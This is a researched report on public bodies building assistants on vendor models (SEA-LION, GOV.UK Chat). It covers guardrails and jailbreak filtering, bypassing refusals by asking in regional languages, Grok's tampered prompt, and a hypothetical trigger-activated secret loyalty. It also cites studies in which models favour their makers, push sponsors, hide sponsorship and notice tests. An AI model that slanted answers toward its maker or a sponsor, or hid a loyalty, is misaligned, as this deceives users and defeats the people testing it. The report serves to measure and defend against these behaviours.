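The next version, 4.5, continued to use Google's models. Montalan (2026), a member of the team, announced it on 20 May 2026, with one model built on Qwen 3.6 and a much smaller one on Google's Gemma 4. Mark Pereira, AI Singapore's head of partnerships, told Thian in *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* that this is a "multi-architectural strategy" and that the team will extend it. Teo explained the reasoning in financial terms, as diversifying because the technology changes fast.

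Alibaba had once competed with SEA-LION. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025), Alibaba's research arm released a Southeast Asian model, SeaLLM, within days of SEA-LION's debut in December 2023.

### Who did the training

Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba's Qwen Powers AI Singapore's latest LLM to Strengthen Multilingual Performance* (2025) reports further training on over 100 billion Southeast Asian tokens without identifying who did it. Alibaba provided the Qwen model and "technical support for advanced post-training", while AI Singapore contributed data, optimisation and evaluation. A reader could easily conclude that Alibaba ran the training.

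AI Singapore says it adapted Qwen3-32B itself. Its model card on Hugging Face states that ["we performed continued pre-training"](#) on the model, and AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-32B-IT* (2025) reports that the team drew the 100 billion tokens from its own collection of over a trillion.

Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model* also credits AI Singapore with the training. Most likely, AI Singapore ran the continued pretraining and Alibaba's engineers advised on the post-training, although the announcement does not explain what their support involved.

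Google was at least as closely involved in the Gemma version. According to Google DeepMind's *AI Singapore*, the team trained the model on Google's cloud, and Google's engineers helped tune the training software, which nearly doubled the speed of each training step. AI Singapore's *Gemma-SEA-LION-v4-27B* lists Google employees in its credits.

A vendor that helps adapt its model gains little extra power over the result, because its original training already produced most of what is in the weights. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and the Singapore adaptation added 100 billion, about 0.3% of the total. If Alibaba had wanted to build in its own interests, it could have done so before AI Singapore downloaded the model.

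However, the vendor's help weakens some checks. An adapter that runs every step itself can trace a new behaviour either to its own data or to the original model. If the vendor's engineers choose settings or supply examples, the adapter also needs a record of what they did. Through joint work, the vendor can also learn which tests the adapter relies on, and a good score is weaker evidence if the vendor knew the test. AI Singapore was right to keep control of the evaluation.

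### What a change of supplier costs

AI Singapore cannot move its trained weights from one company's model to another's. It trained Gemma 3 on 500 billion tokens, but that training did not improve Qwen3, whose weights encode language differently. By the same rule of thumb, the Gemma training took about twice as much computing as the 7-billion-parameter version 1, and the Qwen training took about half as much as version 1.

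The team also has to repeat the preparation. For Gemma 3, it checked whether Google's tokenizer could handle the regional languages and found that it needed no changes. It tested data mixtures on models with 1 and 4 billion parameters before training the large one. It then continued pretraining, fine-tuned the model on sample answers, trained it on preferred and rejected answers, and evaluated it with native speakers. Any safety work has to be repeated too, since the new model has different refusals and weak points.

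Version 4.5 avoided much of this expense because it did not need another long training run. AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT* describes a process that used only distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher", and model merging, which combines the weights of several related models. The student learned to match the probabilities that Alibaba's 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 assigned to each possible next token, on a set of regional instructions that AI Singapore had assembled. This saved money, but it meant that both the starting model and the teacher came from Alibaba. If the teacher slants its answers on a subject that the instructions cover, the student learns to slant its answers too.

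AI Singapore also often starts from models that their vendors have already post-trained, including the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3. It gets a more capable assistant for less work than CENIA, which started from a base version, but it also inherits more of the vendor's decisions.

AI Singapore keeps its data, tests and staff experience when it changes supplier. Its *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* lists over a trillion regional tokens and a set of benchmarks among the project's releases. This supports Araujo's view that a good collection of text outlasts any model trained on it. But the collection can carry traces of an earlier supplier. The team used AI tools to turn documents into sample conversations, and AI Singapore's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4-8B-VL* lists synthetic text among its training data. If one company's model wrote those examples,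 the data may still reflect that model's habits after AI Singapore moves to another company.

Changing the starting model protects AI Singapore fairly well against dependence on one company. It can keep going if a supplier stops publishing weights, tightens its licence or falls behind, though it still needs some company or public project to keep releasing strong models. Changing suppliers does much less to reduce slant, because a move from Google to Alibaba replaces one vendor's choices with another's.

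### The laptop claim and the safety warning

Alibaba and Google both advertise that their version 4 model runs on a laptop with 32 GB of memory. The Qwen model does so only when compressed. Its 33 billion weights take up about 66 GB in the usual 16-bit format, 33 GB at 8 bits and 17 GB at 4 bits, so only the 4-bit copy fits. Alibaba promises no significant loss of performance from compression, but its announcement gives no scores for the compressed copies. For version 4.5, AI Singapore's measurements show 51 GiB of memory in use on data-centre chips.

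A clinic or legal charity that runs a model on a laptop can keep its clients' questions off the vendor's servers, but it would still have to make the model safe. AI Singapore warns in the version 4.5 model card that the model "has not been aligned for safety" and that users should do their own safety training. It adds that nobody tested the model against adversarial prompts, which are written to get around its safeguards. The card for the smaller Qwen model in version 4 carries the same warnings. On its page, IMDA calls SEA-LION "safety-tuned" for the region, but the model cards deserve more weight because they describe particular models, while IMDA describes the whole family.

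The model probably retains some of Alibaba's safety training despite the warning, but AI Singapore does not vouch for it. The team offers separate moderation models, called SEA-Guard, which an adapter can use with SEA-LION or another model. Pereira argues that companies tune safety mostly in English, so people can get past a model's refusals by asking in a Southeast Asian language. He also wants the filters to reflect regional values, so AI Singapore, too, makes choices that the public may want to examine.

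### What SEA-HELM measures

AI Singapore evaluates its models with SEA-HELM, the Southeast Asian Holistic Evaluation of Language Models. The suite covers Burmese, Filipino, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. Its tasks include answering questions, translating, summarising, recognising sentiment and toxic language, drawing inferences, and showing knowledge of grammar and local culture. It also tests whether a model follows precise instructions and holds a two-turn conversation. For version 4.5, the team ran each evaluation eight times and averaged the results.

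Alibaba announced that the SEA-LION version built on its model ranked first among open models with fewer than 200 billion parameters, and Google announced that the version built on its model ranked fourth out of 55. Both rankings come from a test suite run by the organisation that trained the SEA-LION models, so they are not independent evidence, though they are useful for choosing a model to translate or summarise text.

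They also reveal almost nothing about political or commercial slant. Most of the tasks have a reference answer, and a model could match it every time and still repeat a government's line on a territorial dispute. The toxicity task might catch a model that labels criticism of a state as abuse, but this would only lower the score slightly, without showing why. The conversation test leaves more room for opinion, and another AI model judges the answers. The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for version 4's smaller Qwen model and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b for version 4.5. The suite therefore brings in a third company's preferences, and because the judge changed, the two versions' conversation scores are not directly comparable.

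Neither of those model cards reports a separate test for inherited slant, even though bias in political beliefs was one of AI Singapore's reasons for starting the project. Such a test would be unusually informative because SEA-LION has versions built on different developers' models. A tester could ask the Gemma, Qwen and Apertus versions the same questions about the South China Sea in Vietnamese and Filipino. The tester could also ask where to shop online, to see whether the Qwen version favours Lazada, which Alibaba owns, over its rival Shopee. The unmodified Qwen would be the baseline, as Llama would for Latam-GPT. The models differ in size and training, so only large differences would mean much. AI Singapore's *Apertus-SEA-LION-v4-8B-IT* would be especially useful for tracing an answer to its source, because the team describes it as fully open and has released the post-training data. Researchers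 have already begun to examine how Qwen handles China-related topics internally.

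## GOV.UK Chat: a public service on a rented model

GOV.UK Chat is an AI assistant that uses the official guidance on GOV.UK, the British government's website, to answer questions. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team of civil servants behind the site, built it on rented models. Unlike CENIA and AI Singapore, which downloaded weights and retrained them, GDS does not train the model and controls only the software around it.

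GOV.UK Chat has been available in the GOV.UK phone app since 26 March 2026, and GDS announced it on 14 May. In August, GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still described it as experimental. It was not yet on the website, where GDS planned to start testing it later in the year.

### From OpenAI to Anthropic

GDS built the first prototype in July 2023. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the answers, according to a GDS data scientist's comment under GDS's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024). For a larger pilot on the website, GDS moved to two newer OpenAI models, according to its *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024). By July 2025 it had switched from OpenAI to Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude.

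| Stage | Model that wrote the answers | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023, invited pilot | GPT-3.5 | 1,000 invited | Not stated |
| From November 2024, website pilot | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini | 10,136 | 23,838 |
| October 2025, app pilot | Claude Sonnet 4 | 641 | 2,670 |
| First seven weeks in the app, 2026 | Claude (version not stated) | Over 7,800 | Over 15,000 |

The last row comes from GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) and covers a period when GDS was not advertising the assistant. The app had 563,000 registered users in May, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026), so only about 1.4% of them had tried it.

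GDS also tested open models. Its lead product manager, Sam Dub, wrote in *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) that the team chose the most accurate model that was fast enough. In *Electronic Government* (2025), Lloyd, a minister, gave the House of Lords a longer list of criteria: performance, security, data protection, cost and government standards. Neither mentioned that the vendor might influence the answers.

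Lloyd also said that civil servants were developing the assistant entirely within GDS. GDS's *GOV.UK Chat*, the official record of the tool, adds that Anthropic gave advice and engineering support. Lloyd said in a later answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that GDS had worked on the filters with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Anthropic therefore helped design the checks on its own model. Its engineers know Claude best, but their involvement makes the checks less independent, much as Alibaba's help did at SEA-LION.

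### How an official page becomes an answer

GDS starts with more than 700,000 pages and removes those that are likely to contain personal data or are otherwise unsuitable. About 100,000 remain, which it splits at their headings into roughly 700,000 passages. Titan, an Amazon model, converts each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. The assistant then handles a question in roughly these steps:

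1. Ordinary software looks for phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers, and rejects the question if it finds any.
2. Claude judges whether the question is a jailbreak, an attempt to trick the system into misbehaving.
3. Claude classifies the question, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or something the guidance can answer. It then picks a response from a fixed set, which includes asking the user to clarify.
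4. Titan converts the question into numbers, and the software finds the passages closest in meaning. It moves current and authoritative documents up the list.
5. Claude writes an answer from those passages and links to the pages. The system prompt tells it to use only GOV.UK guidance.
6. Claude receives the answer again with a different prompt and checks it against a numbered list of rules. The user sees the answer only if it passes.

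The last check looks for content such as personal information, advice on anything illegal, and political rhetoric, according to GDS's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*. GDS decided to add this check in 2024, after colleagues deliberately attacked the system and found problems that a better prompt seemed unlikely to fix. According to GDS's *Output guardrails* (2024), the team put all the rules into one request because separate requests would have cost more and taken longer. It accepted that a single request would be less transparent and that a complicated prompt might fail.

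GDS preferred retrieval to fine-tuning because the guidance changes often. When a department publishes a new page, the system adds it to the index, whereas a fine-tuned model would need more training.

### What the pilots found

GDS reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% in its latest. GDS did the scoring itself, using subject experts and automated tools. An answer counted as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many that failed still answered part of the question. GDS reworked the search, the prompts and the filters between pilots as well as changing the model, so the improvement doesn't show that Claude is better than OpenAI's models.

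The assistant answered 88% of the questions within its scope, in 10.7 seconds on average. GDS says the public version performs as well as the last pilot. If all of the first 15,000 public questions had been in scope, the assistant would have answered about 13,200 of them, and about 1,300 of those answers would have been inaccurate or incomplete.

There is less evidence on usefulness. In a survey of app users, 73% found the assistant useful and 64% were satisfied. These figures probably come from the only app survey that GDS lists, which had 45 responses, because 33 and 29 out of 45 round to those percentages. With so few responses, the true share who found it useful could be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. In 2023, nearly 70% of 157 people found the much weaker prototype useful, and just under 65% were satisfied. The surveys show no clear gain in satisfaction, although accuracy improved a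 good deal over those two years.

GDS also reports in its record of the tool that the assistant was faster and easier than browsing the site, but only comparable to using its search box. Elsewhere, GDS claims that the assistant scored better on government questions than widely used consumer assistants, but does not give the scores. None of these reports gives a running cost.

An accuracy score can miss answers that are correct but misleading. For *Government launches AI chatbot*, the British consumer organisation Which? asked GOV.UK Chat whether people start paying tax when they earn £12,570 a year, and it said no. The answer is correct because tax begins on income above that amount, but Which? pointed out that it could mislead someone trying to work out when deductions start.

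GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts during the two larger pilots and says its filters stopped them all. The count can include only attempts that somebody noticed. The AI Security Institute found the system resilient overall but could not guarantee that every future attempt would fail.

GDS's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging the system: groundedness (keeping to the retrieved text), relevance, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability and reputational safety. None specifically measures whether the answers favour Anthropic, Amazon or a political position, although an answer that obviously did so might fail on accuracy or reputational safety.

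### What GDS controls and what it cannot see

GDS can change the prompt, the documents, the ranking and the filters whenever it likes. It can also change vendor, as it has done once, without the long training runs that AI Singapore had to repeat, though it then has to adjust its prompts and rerun its tests.

GDS may now find it a little harder to leave Anthropic. It first reached Claude through an Amazon interface that works with many vendors' models. Its *Use Anthropic SDK for Anthropic models* (2025) explains that the developers switched to Anthropic's own software because the Amazon interface hid some of Claude's features and made it difficult to reuse parts of a prompt cheaply. The new software makes it easier to move Claude between cloud companies, but code written for one vendor's features must be rewritten to use another's.

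Claude runs on Amazon's servers inside the government's own account, which limits who can see the public's questions but does not let GDS inspect the model's weights or training data. A member of the House of Lords asked whether the government had known, when it selected Anthropic, that the company had downloaded over 7 million pirated books for training. Lloyd (2025), in a second *Electronic Government* answer, replied that officials had carried out risk assessments, but she did not say whether the government had known.

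A vendor or cloud company can also put its own instructions or filters between the customer and the weights. The customer cannot easily tell whether a refusal came from such a filter or from training.

GOV.UK Chat bases its answers on retrieved government guidance, which leaves less room for a vendor's slant than an open-ended chatbot would. An answer about the State Pension should match a passage that civil servants wrote, and the user gets a link to check it. The assistant also declines questions outside that guidance, including many of those most likely to prompt a political opinion.

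Claude still decides what to keep from several passages, which option to mention first and whether a question asks for advice, which the assistant declines to give, or for facts. Suppose a small business asks what to consider before buying AI software, and the guidance warns against depending on one supplier. Claude could leave out the warning and still take every sentence from official text. That answer would pass a test of groundedness, and someone marking it for completeness would notice the omission only if they knew the guidance included the warning.

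What the model learned in training can also affect its answers. According to GDS's record, the system instructs the model to ignore its training data, but a model can't even understand the question without what it learned in training. In 2024, the GDS data scientist claimed only that the prompt made the model rely "mainly" on the retrieved text.

The final filter is weak protection against bias because Claude runs it too. If Claude's training left it unable to recognise a bias in its own answer, it would probably miss the bias when checking. GDS could use another vendor's model for the last check. It could also send the same passages to two vendors' models and have staff read the answers that differ. GDS's agreement with Amazon already allows it to test models from different suppliers. The two models might share some political biases, but they are unlikely to share a bias towards Anthropic.

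Outsiders can't fully reproduce the service for such a comparison. In *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (2025), GDS says it decided to publish the code but keep the prompts and some settings private, because testing had shown that the prompts would help attackers.

### What happened to Grok

In 2025, xAI's assistant Grok malfunctioned in public several times after changes by its vendor. On 14 May, people on the social network X tagged Grok under posts about baseball and other unrelated subjects and got replies about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had promoted. xAI said that early that morning someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its code review, but did not name the person responsible. It began publishing Grok's system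 prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring.

On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised four days later and blamed an update to code that it said was independent of the underlying language model. For 16 hours, Grok had run with outdated instructions to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, so it repeated extremist views from users. xAI removed the old code and published the new prompt.

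The third fault, also in July, was that Grok 4 tended to look up Musk's opinions. xAI traced this to what the model had learned about its origin. The company changed the prompt again and published the change.

By xAI's account, the first two faults came from the prompt and code of its bot on X, so they would not have affected an organisation renting the model through xAI's interface, where customers write their own system prompts. The searches for Musk's views probably came from the weights, so a ministry that gave the rented model a web-search tool might have seen the same behaviour, and xAI's new prompt for its own product would not have fixed it. GOV.UK Chat avoids this particular problem because it searches only its own index of official pages.

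These distinctions depend on xAI's explanations, which a customer cannot check. Publishing a prompt lets outsiders read the instructions, but it doesn't prove that the live service uses only those instructions.

### What a purchasing contract can prove

A public body that cannot inspect a model can still require the vendor to make promises about it. The US government has tried this for political bias with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. The order sets two "unbiased AI principles" for language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions accurately and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" requires it not to slant answers towards a dogma. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily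 see them.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, gave agencies their instructions on 11 December 2025 as director of the White House budget office. His memorandum asks vendors for at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy;
- a model card or similar document, summarising training, risks and test results;
- guidance for users;
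- a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more information can ask about the stages of training, the system prompt, the vendor's bias tests and any changes made by other companies that supply the model. The rules discourage agencies from demanding the model's weights.

These disclosures can show which instructions the vendor admits to giving and how the model scored on questions the vendor chose. They also give the agency something to enforce. According to *What OMB M-26-04 Means for Federal Agencies Deploying AI*, a post by Fiddler AI, which sells AI monitoring, compliance affects payment, and agencies can end a contract over a breach. But a disclosure cannot prove that the model has no undisclosed aim, and it can go out of date within hours. A truthful account of Grok's prompt on 13 May 2025 would have been out of date the next morning, when somebody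 changed the prompt.

On the legal site Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticises the memorandum for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The rules cover facts and ideology but not commercial favouritism. This gap matters to anyone adapting a model, because an assistant could recommend its maker's products without saying anything false or partisan.

The US government's politics also affect what counts as neutral, since the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of a dogma. A vendor that retrains its model to satisfy federal buyers could pass those politics on to customers abroad. Lloyd mentioned no promise from Anthropic about slanted output in either of the 2025 answers, so the British service may have less contractual protection than an American agency.

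The US rules appear to still be in place. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to revise their purchasing policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*. The law firm seems to list models under free, open-source licences among the exceptions, which would exempt many of the models an agency could download and adapt. The memorandum lapses on 11 December 2027 unless the budget office acts before then, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*.

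### Fixing the version and repeating the tests

A customer can guard against some unannounced changes by version pinning, which means requesting a specific dated version of a model instead of a general name that the vendor can switch to a newer version. In the October 2025 pilot, GDS used the version of Claude Sonnet 4 dated 14 May 2025. Pinning lets staff test a new version alongside the old one before the public uses it.

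The customer still has to trust that the same name always refers to the same weights, and the software that runs those weights can change too. In September 2025, Anthropic reported faults in its systems that had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks. One fault sent requests for Sonnet 4 to wrongly configured servers, including a small share of those made through Amazon's service, which GDS uses. Pinning a version would not have prevented this fault. It also preserves any slant the chosen version has, and vendors eventually retire old versions.

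Regression tests can catch some of what pinning misses. The customer asks the model the same questions after every change, and regularly in between, and compares the new answers with the old ones. GDS already has sets of questions with ideal answers, and it monitors live conversations. Frequent tests would probably have caught a fault like the one in May, when Grok gave the same political reply to unrelated questions.

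Those tests need staff to maintain them and read the results. CNews' *Британскую госслужбу цифровых услуг отфутболивают в третье по счету ведомство* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the government had moved GDS to its third department in three years. Laura Gilbert, a former head of data science in the prime minister's office, warned that such moves can lead technical staff to leave, and that the best quickly find other jobs.

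Rare faults are hard to rule out even with a stable team. If testers check *n* independent answers and find no fault, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions in the app pilot. If it had looked for slant and found none, the rate could still have been as high as 3/1,338, or 0.22%, about 34 of the first 15,000 public questions. Even that limit assumes that the test questions resemble the public's and that the markers can recognise a slanted answer. A model with a secret loyalty that appears only after a certain phrase would pass every test that left the phrase out. Researchers have already put questions about Anthropic, Amazon or their competitors to models from several companies, but GDS does not mention any such questions in its published descriptions of its tests.

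## Tests of whether models favour the companies that made them

Language models tend to favour the company that their system prompt names as their maker, and some favour their real maker without any such prompt. Someone adapting a model can rewrite the prompt but inherits any preference in the weights. A test of favouritism is therefore most useful when it shows whether the preference comes from the prompt or the weights.

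### Preference for the assistant's own name

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) reports 72 experiments on eight models, with about 41,000 queries. In the main task, a model received 16 words, half of them pleasant ("joy") and half unpleasant ("agony"), and had to write one of two names, such as GPT or Gemini, after each. The score was the share of words on which the model favoured itself, by giving its own name to a pleasant word or its rival's name to an unpleasant one. Random answers would score about 50%.

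On their public chat sites, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 87% and 98%. When the team repeated the test through OpenAI's developer interface, GPT-4o scored 51% against Claude and 53% against Gemini, no better than chance. This is probably because the chat site's system prompt identifies the model as ChatGPT, while the developer interface adds no such line. Without one, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash seemed to have no stable identity, and both answered Claude 2.0 when the team asked which version of Claude they were.

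Lehr and colleagues then added one line to the system prompt, giving the model either its true name or its rival's, and ran each version 240 times.

| Model tested | Preference measured | Score with true name | Score with rival's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT over Gemini | 94% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | Sam Altman over Sundar Pichai | 38% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini over GPT | 99% | 56% |
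| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |

The result for chief executives is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Even when given its true name, GPT-4o preferred Google's Pichai to OpenAI's Altman, and Gemini preferred Pichai whichever name it was given. Lehr and colleagues think Pichai's fame explains this.

The line "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference, so mentioning the name was not enough. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference. The team found the same pattern in open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral families. When it replaced the names with words such as "me" and "not me", GPT-4o and Gemini linked "me" with good words even without a system prompt. The models' general tendency to link themselves with good words therefore seems to be in the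 weights, while the prompt determines which name and company benefit.

The preference also affected practical judgements, though much less. The team asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate a security product built on one company's model, the safety of a hospital chatbot, and a job candidate who had praised one AI model and dismissed another. When GPT-4o was told it was ChatGPT, it rated the hospital chatbot's safety 4.8 out of 7 if GPT powered the chatbot and 4.6 if Gemini did. When it was told it was Gemini, the ratings were 4.6 and 5.1. Across all three tasks, the models significantly favoured the option that matched their assigned name in 20 of 24 tests. Most gaps were less than a quarter of a point, so they would matter mainly in a choice between closely matched options.

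### What happens when an adapter renames the assistant

Renaming the assistant probably moves the preference to the new name. In one variant, Lehr and colleagues told the models they were Kingo, an assistant from a company called Ramp AI, both of which were invented. The models then favoured Kingo and Ramp AI, although they could not have learned about either in training.

A health ministry that introduces a downloaded model as its own assistant may therefore weaken the model's preference for the vendor and create a preference for the ministry. Someone who asks whether the ministry handled a vaccine shortage well could get an answer that is too favourable to it. Lehr and colleagues did not test public bodies, so an organisation that adapts a model should include its own name in any test. It should also check for the vendor's name in the default prompt that comes with some downloadable models.

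Renaming a model may have less effect on models that have learned who made them. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash easily took on a false identity, but some newer models identify their maker without being told.

### How models discuss their makers' scandals

Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, found favouritism in a more natural setting. They gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 real news stories, each of which reflected badly on one of those companies. Their questions, built from 25 templates, included whether a story was accurate, whether it justified a boycott and how regulators should respond. Other models scored the answers from 1 to 5 for tone, content and completeness.

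A simple average would mislead, because some companies have worse scandals and some models are gentler about everyone. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this equation:

score = overall mean + model + story + judge + question template + θ × χ

The first five terms allow for things such as how gentle a model is and how well a story is received in general. χ is +½ when the story is about the model's own maker and −½ when it is about another company. θ, which they call partiality, is the extra favour a company's models show that company. A θ of 1 would equal the full four-point width of the scoring scale. To see whether chance could explain a result, they shuffled the unexplained part of the scores a million times and re-estimated θ each time.

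| Company | θ for its three models (95% interval) | θ for selected open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | +0.148 (0.135 to 0.161) | none tested |
| DeepSeek | +0.082 (0.065 to 0.099) | V3.2 +0.133; R1 +0.065 |
| Anthropic | +0.047 (0.031 to 0.064) | none tested |
| OpenAI | +0.036 (0.023 to 0.048) | gpt-oss-120b +0.047 |
| Alibaba | +0.004 (−0.015 to 0.022) | Qwen3 235B +0.015 |
| Meta | −0.003 (−0.017 to 0.012) | Llama 3.3 70B −0.007 |
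| Google | −0.011 (−0.025 to 0.002) | Gemma 4 31B −0.025 |

xAI's result amounts to about 0.6 of a point on the five-point scale. Claude Sonnet 4, which GDS used in its October 2025 pilot, had a θ of +0.057, or roughly a quarter of a point. GOV.UK Chat would rarely face such questions, but an assistant that helped officials to assess AI suppliers would.

The results are more reassuring for CENIA and AI Singapore, whose main starting models came from Meta, Google and Alibaba. But the finding for Alibaba is based on only about a dozen stories, and none of the figures covers shopping advice or politics.

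The favouritism probably comes from the models' weights, because Finke and Casper describe no system prompt for the models they tested, and two of Anthropic's models sometimes volunteered that Anthropic had made them. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss-120b or DeepSeek-R1 to adapt it should therefore expect to inherit some of the favouritism.

The experiment does not show why a model favours its developer. A company might train its model to protect the company's reputation, or train it on staff writing that happens to be flattering. The tendency might also develop in training without anyone intending it. Under Anthropic's published rules, Claude should not privilege the company's interests, but it should also be cautious about actions of its own that could harm the company's reputation.

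Disbelief in the stories may explain part of Anthropic's result. A keyword search flagged possible doubts that a story was real in 22% of Anthropic's models' answers about Anthropic and 9% of their answers about other companies. The main results were almost unchanged after adjusting for whether a story appeared after a model's training data ended.

For each of the four companies whose models favoured them, the newest model had the lowest θ of that company's models, or tied for it, although the gap at OpenAI was negligible. The companies may be reducing this bias, or newer models may be better at recognising tests. At least 23 answers from Claude models included a remark that the model might be facing a test.

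### Whether models share their creators' politics

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, looked for political differences by asking 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures, rather than asking the models for their opinions. Each model wrote its descriptions in whichever of the United Nations' six official languages it supported. In a new conversation, the researchers showed the model its own description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, from very negative to very positive. They averaged the ratings across 61 political tags, such as support for the European Union.

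Answers differed most along a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Those in English, French and Spanish were nearer the progressive end than those in Arabic, Chinese and Russian. Answers also differed by the developer's region. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively highly, while models from Arab countries rated the same people lower.

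Combining language and region made the contrast sharper. American companies' models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese companies' models answering in Chinese were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders, with some exceptions.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to people who supported the United States and Europe than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was.

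These results do not show that any company intended its model's politics. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most companies reveal too little about how they build their models. The choice of training text, the people hired to rate answers and the market a company serves could all produce such differences. The results are also hard to explain by owners' wishes alone, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models resembled xAI's, and Meta's resembled Google's, although the companies have very different leaders.

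Another weakness of the method is that each model rated its own descriptions, so a model that reads praise into neutral text would look more favourable than one that does not. Using the same judge for all the descriptions would have separated favourable writing from generous rating.

The questions contained no political instructions, so the differences between open-weight models probably come from their weights. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon and a co-author, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training and argues that the language of the prompt amplifies it. If that is right, CENIA's base model was a safer starting point than the post-trained models that AI Singapore often uses.

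Further training may also shift a model's politics a long way. Silma, a Saudi model built on Google's Gemma, scored at the opposite end of the main scale from Google's Gemini. Gemma and Gemini are different models, so this is only weak evidence. Buyl and colleagues reject the idea of a neutral midpoint and recommend treating a model's ideology as one criterion for choosing it, alongside cost and accuracy.

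### Sponsors, advertising and well-known brands

In the flight-booking experiments by Wu and colleagues, the preference for a sponsor came from the system prompt. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in each trial so that a model's existing bias towards a brand would not affect the result.

The team also tested other conflicts between customer and company. Claude 4.5 Opus was among the models least likely to recommend the more expensive flight, but in another test it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro recommended a sponsored service in 31% of cases where it could have solved the customer's problem itself.

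Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the tests on ten open-weight models. On average, the models recommended the expensive sponsored flight 47% of the time, with rates ranging from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. A compressed copy of Gemma 3 27B, one of the models SEA-LION is built on, did so 44% of the time. In another test, the ten models promoted payday lenders to users in financial distress in 96% of trials.

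An organisation that downloads and adapts one of these models writes its own system prompt, so it can leave out any sponsor. The model will still readily follow a sponsor's instructions, which matters if a contractor runs the service and can edit the prompt. Maier and colleagues also found that sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% when the customer first asked for a neutral comparison table. The organisation could build that request into its software as a defence.

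According to Maier and colleagues, OpenAI began a pilot of ads in ChatGPT in January 2026 that reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. The marketing firm Goodie writes that the ads appear below the answer, not inside it, which suggests that they come from the surrounding software rather than the model's weights.

Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) raises the greater worry that the answers themselves could favour a paying party or the model's corporate owners. Ordinary accuracy tests might miss this. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), instructing models to serve ads lowered their scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

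A preference for the maker's products can also be hard to distinguish from a preference for famous brands. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) reports that well-known brands won almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but that this dominance disappeared once quality differed. In *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026), global suppliers dominated the answers to English questions, but the same model named a local supplier in every run when asked in the local language.

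### A name-swap test for adapters

Anyone adapting a model can test it for favouritism by asking the same question many times and changing only the company's name. This is a black-box test, so it also works on a rented model.

1. Write realistic questions in every language the service uses. In some, make one company's offer clearly better, since identical offers exaggerate the effect of fame.
2. Put the vendor, a rival of similar fame and an invented company into each question in turn. Add the adapter's own name where it makes sense.
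3. Put the same questions to a reference model from a company that is not among those named. If this model also prefers the vendor, fame is a likely reason.
4. Decide in advance how large a difference would matter, and collect enough answers to detect it.
5. Repeat the test with the service's real system prompt, with a prompt that gives the vendor's name, and with none. If the weights are downloaded and the preference remains without a prompt, it is probably in the weights.

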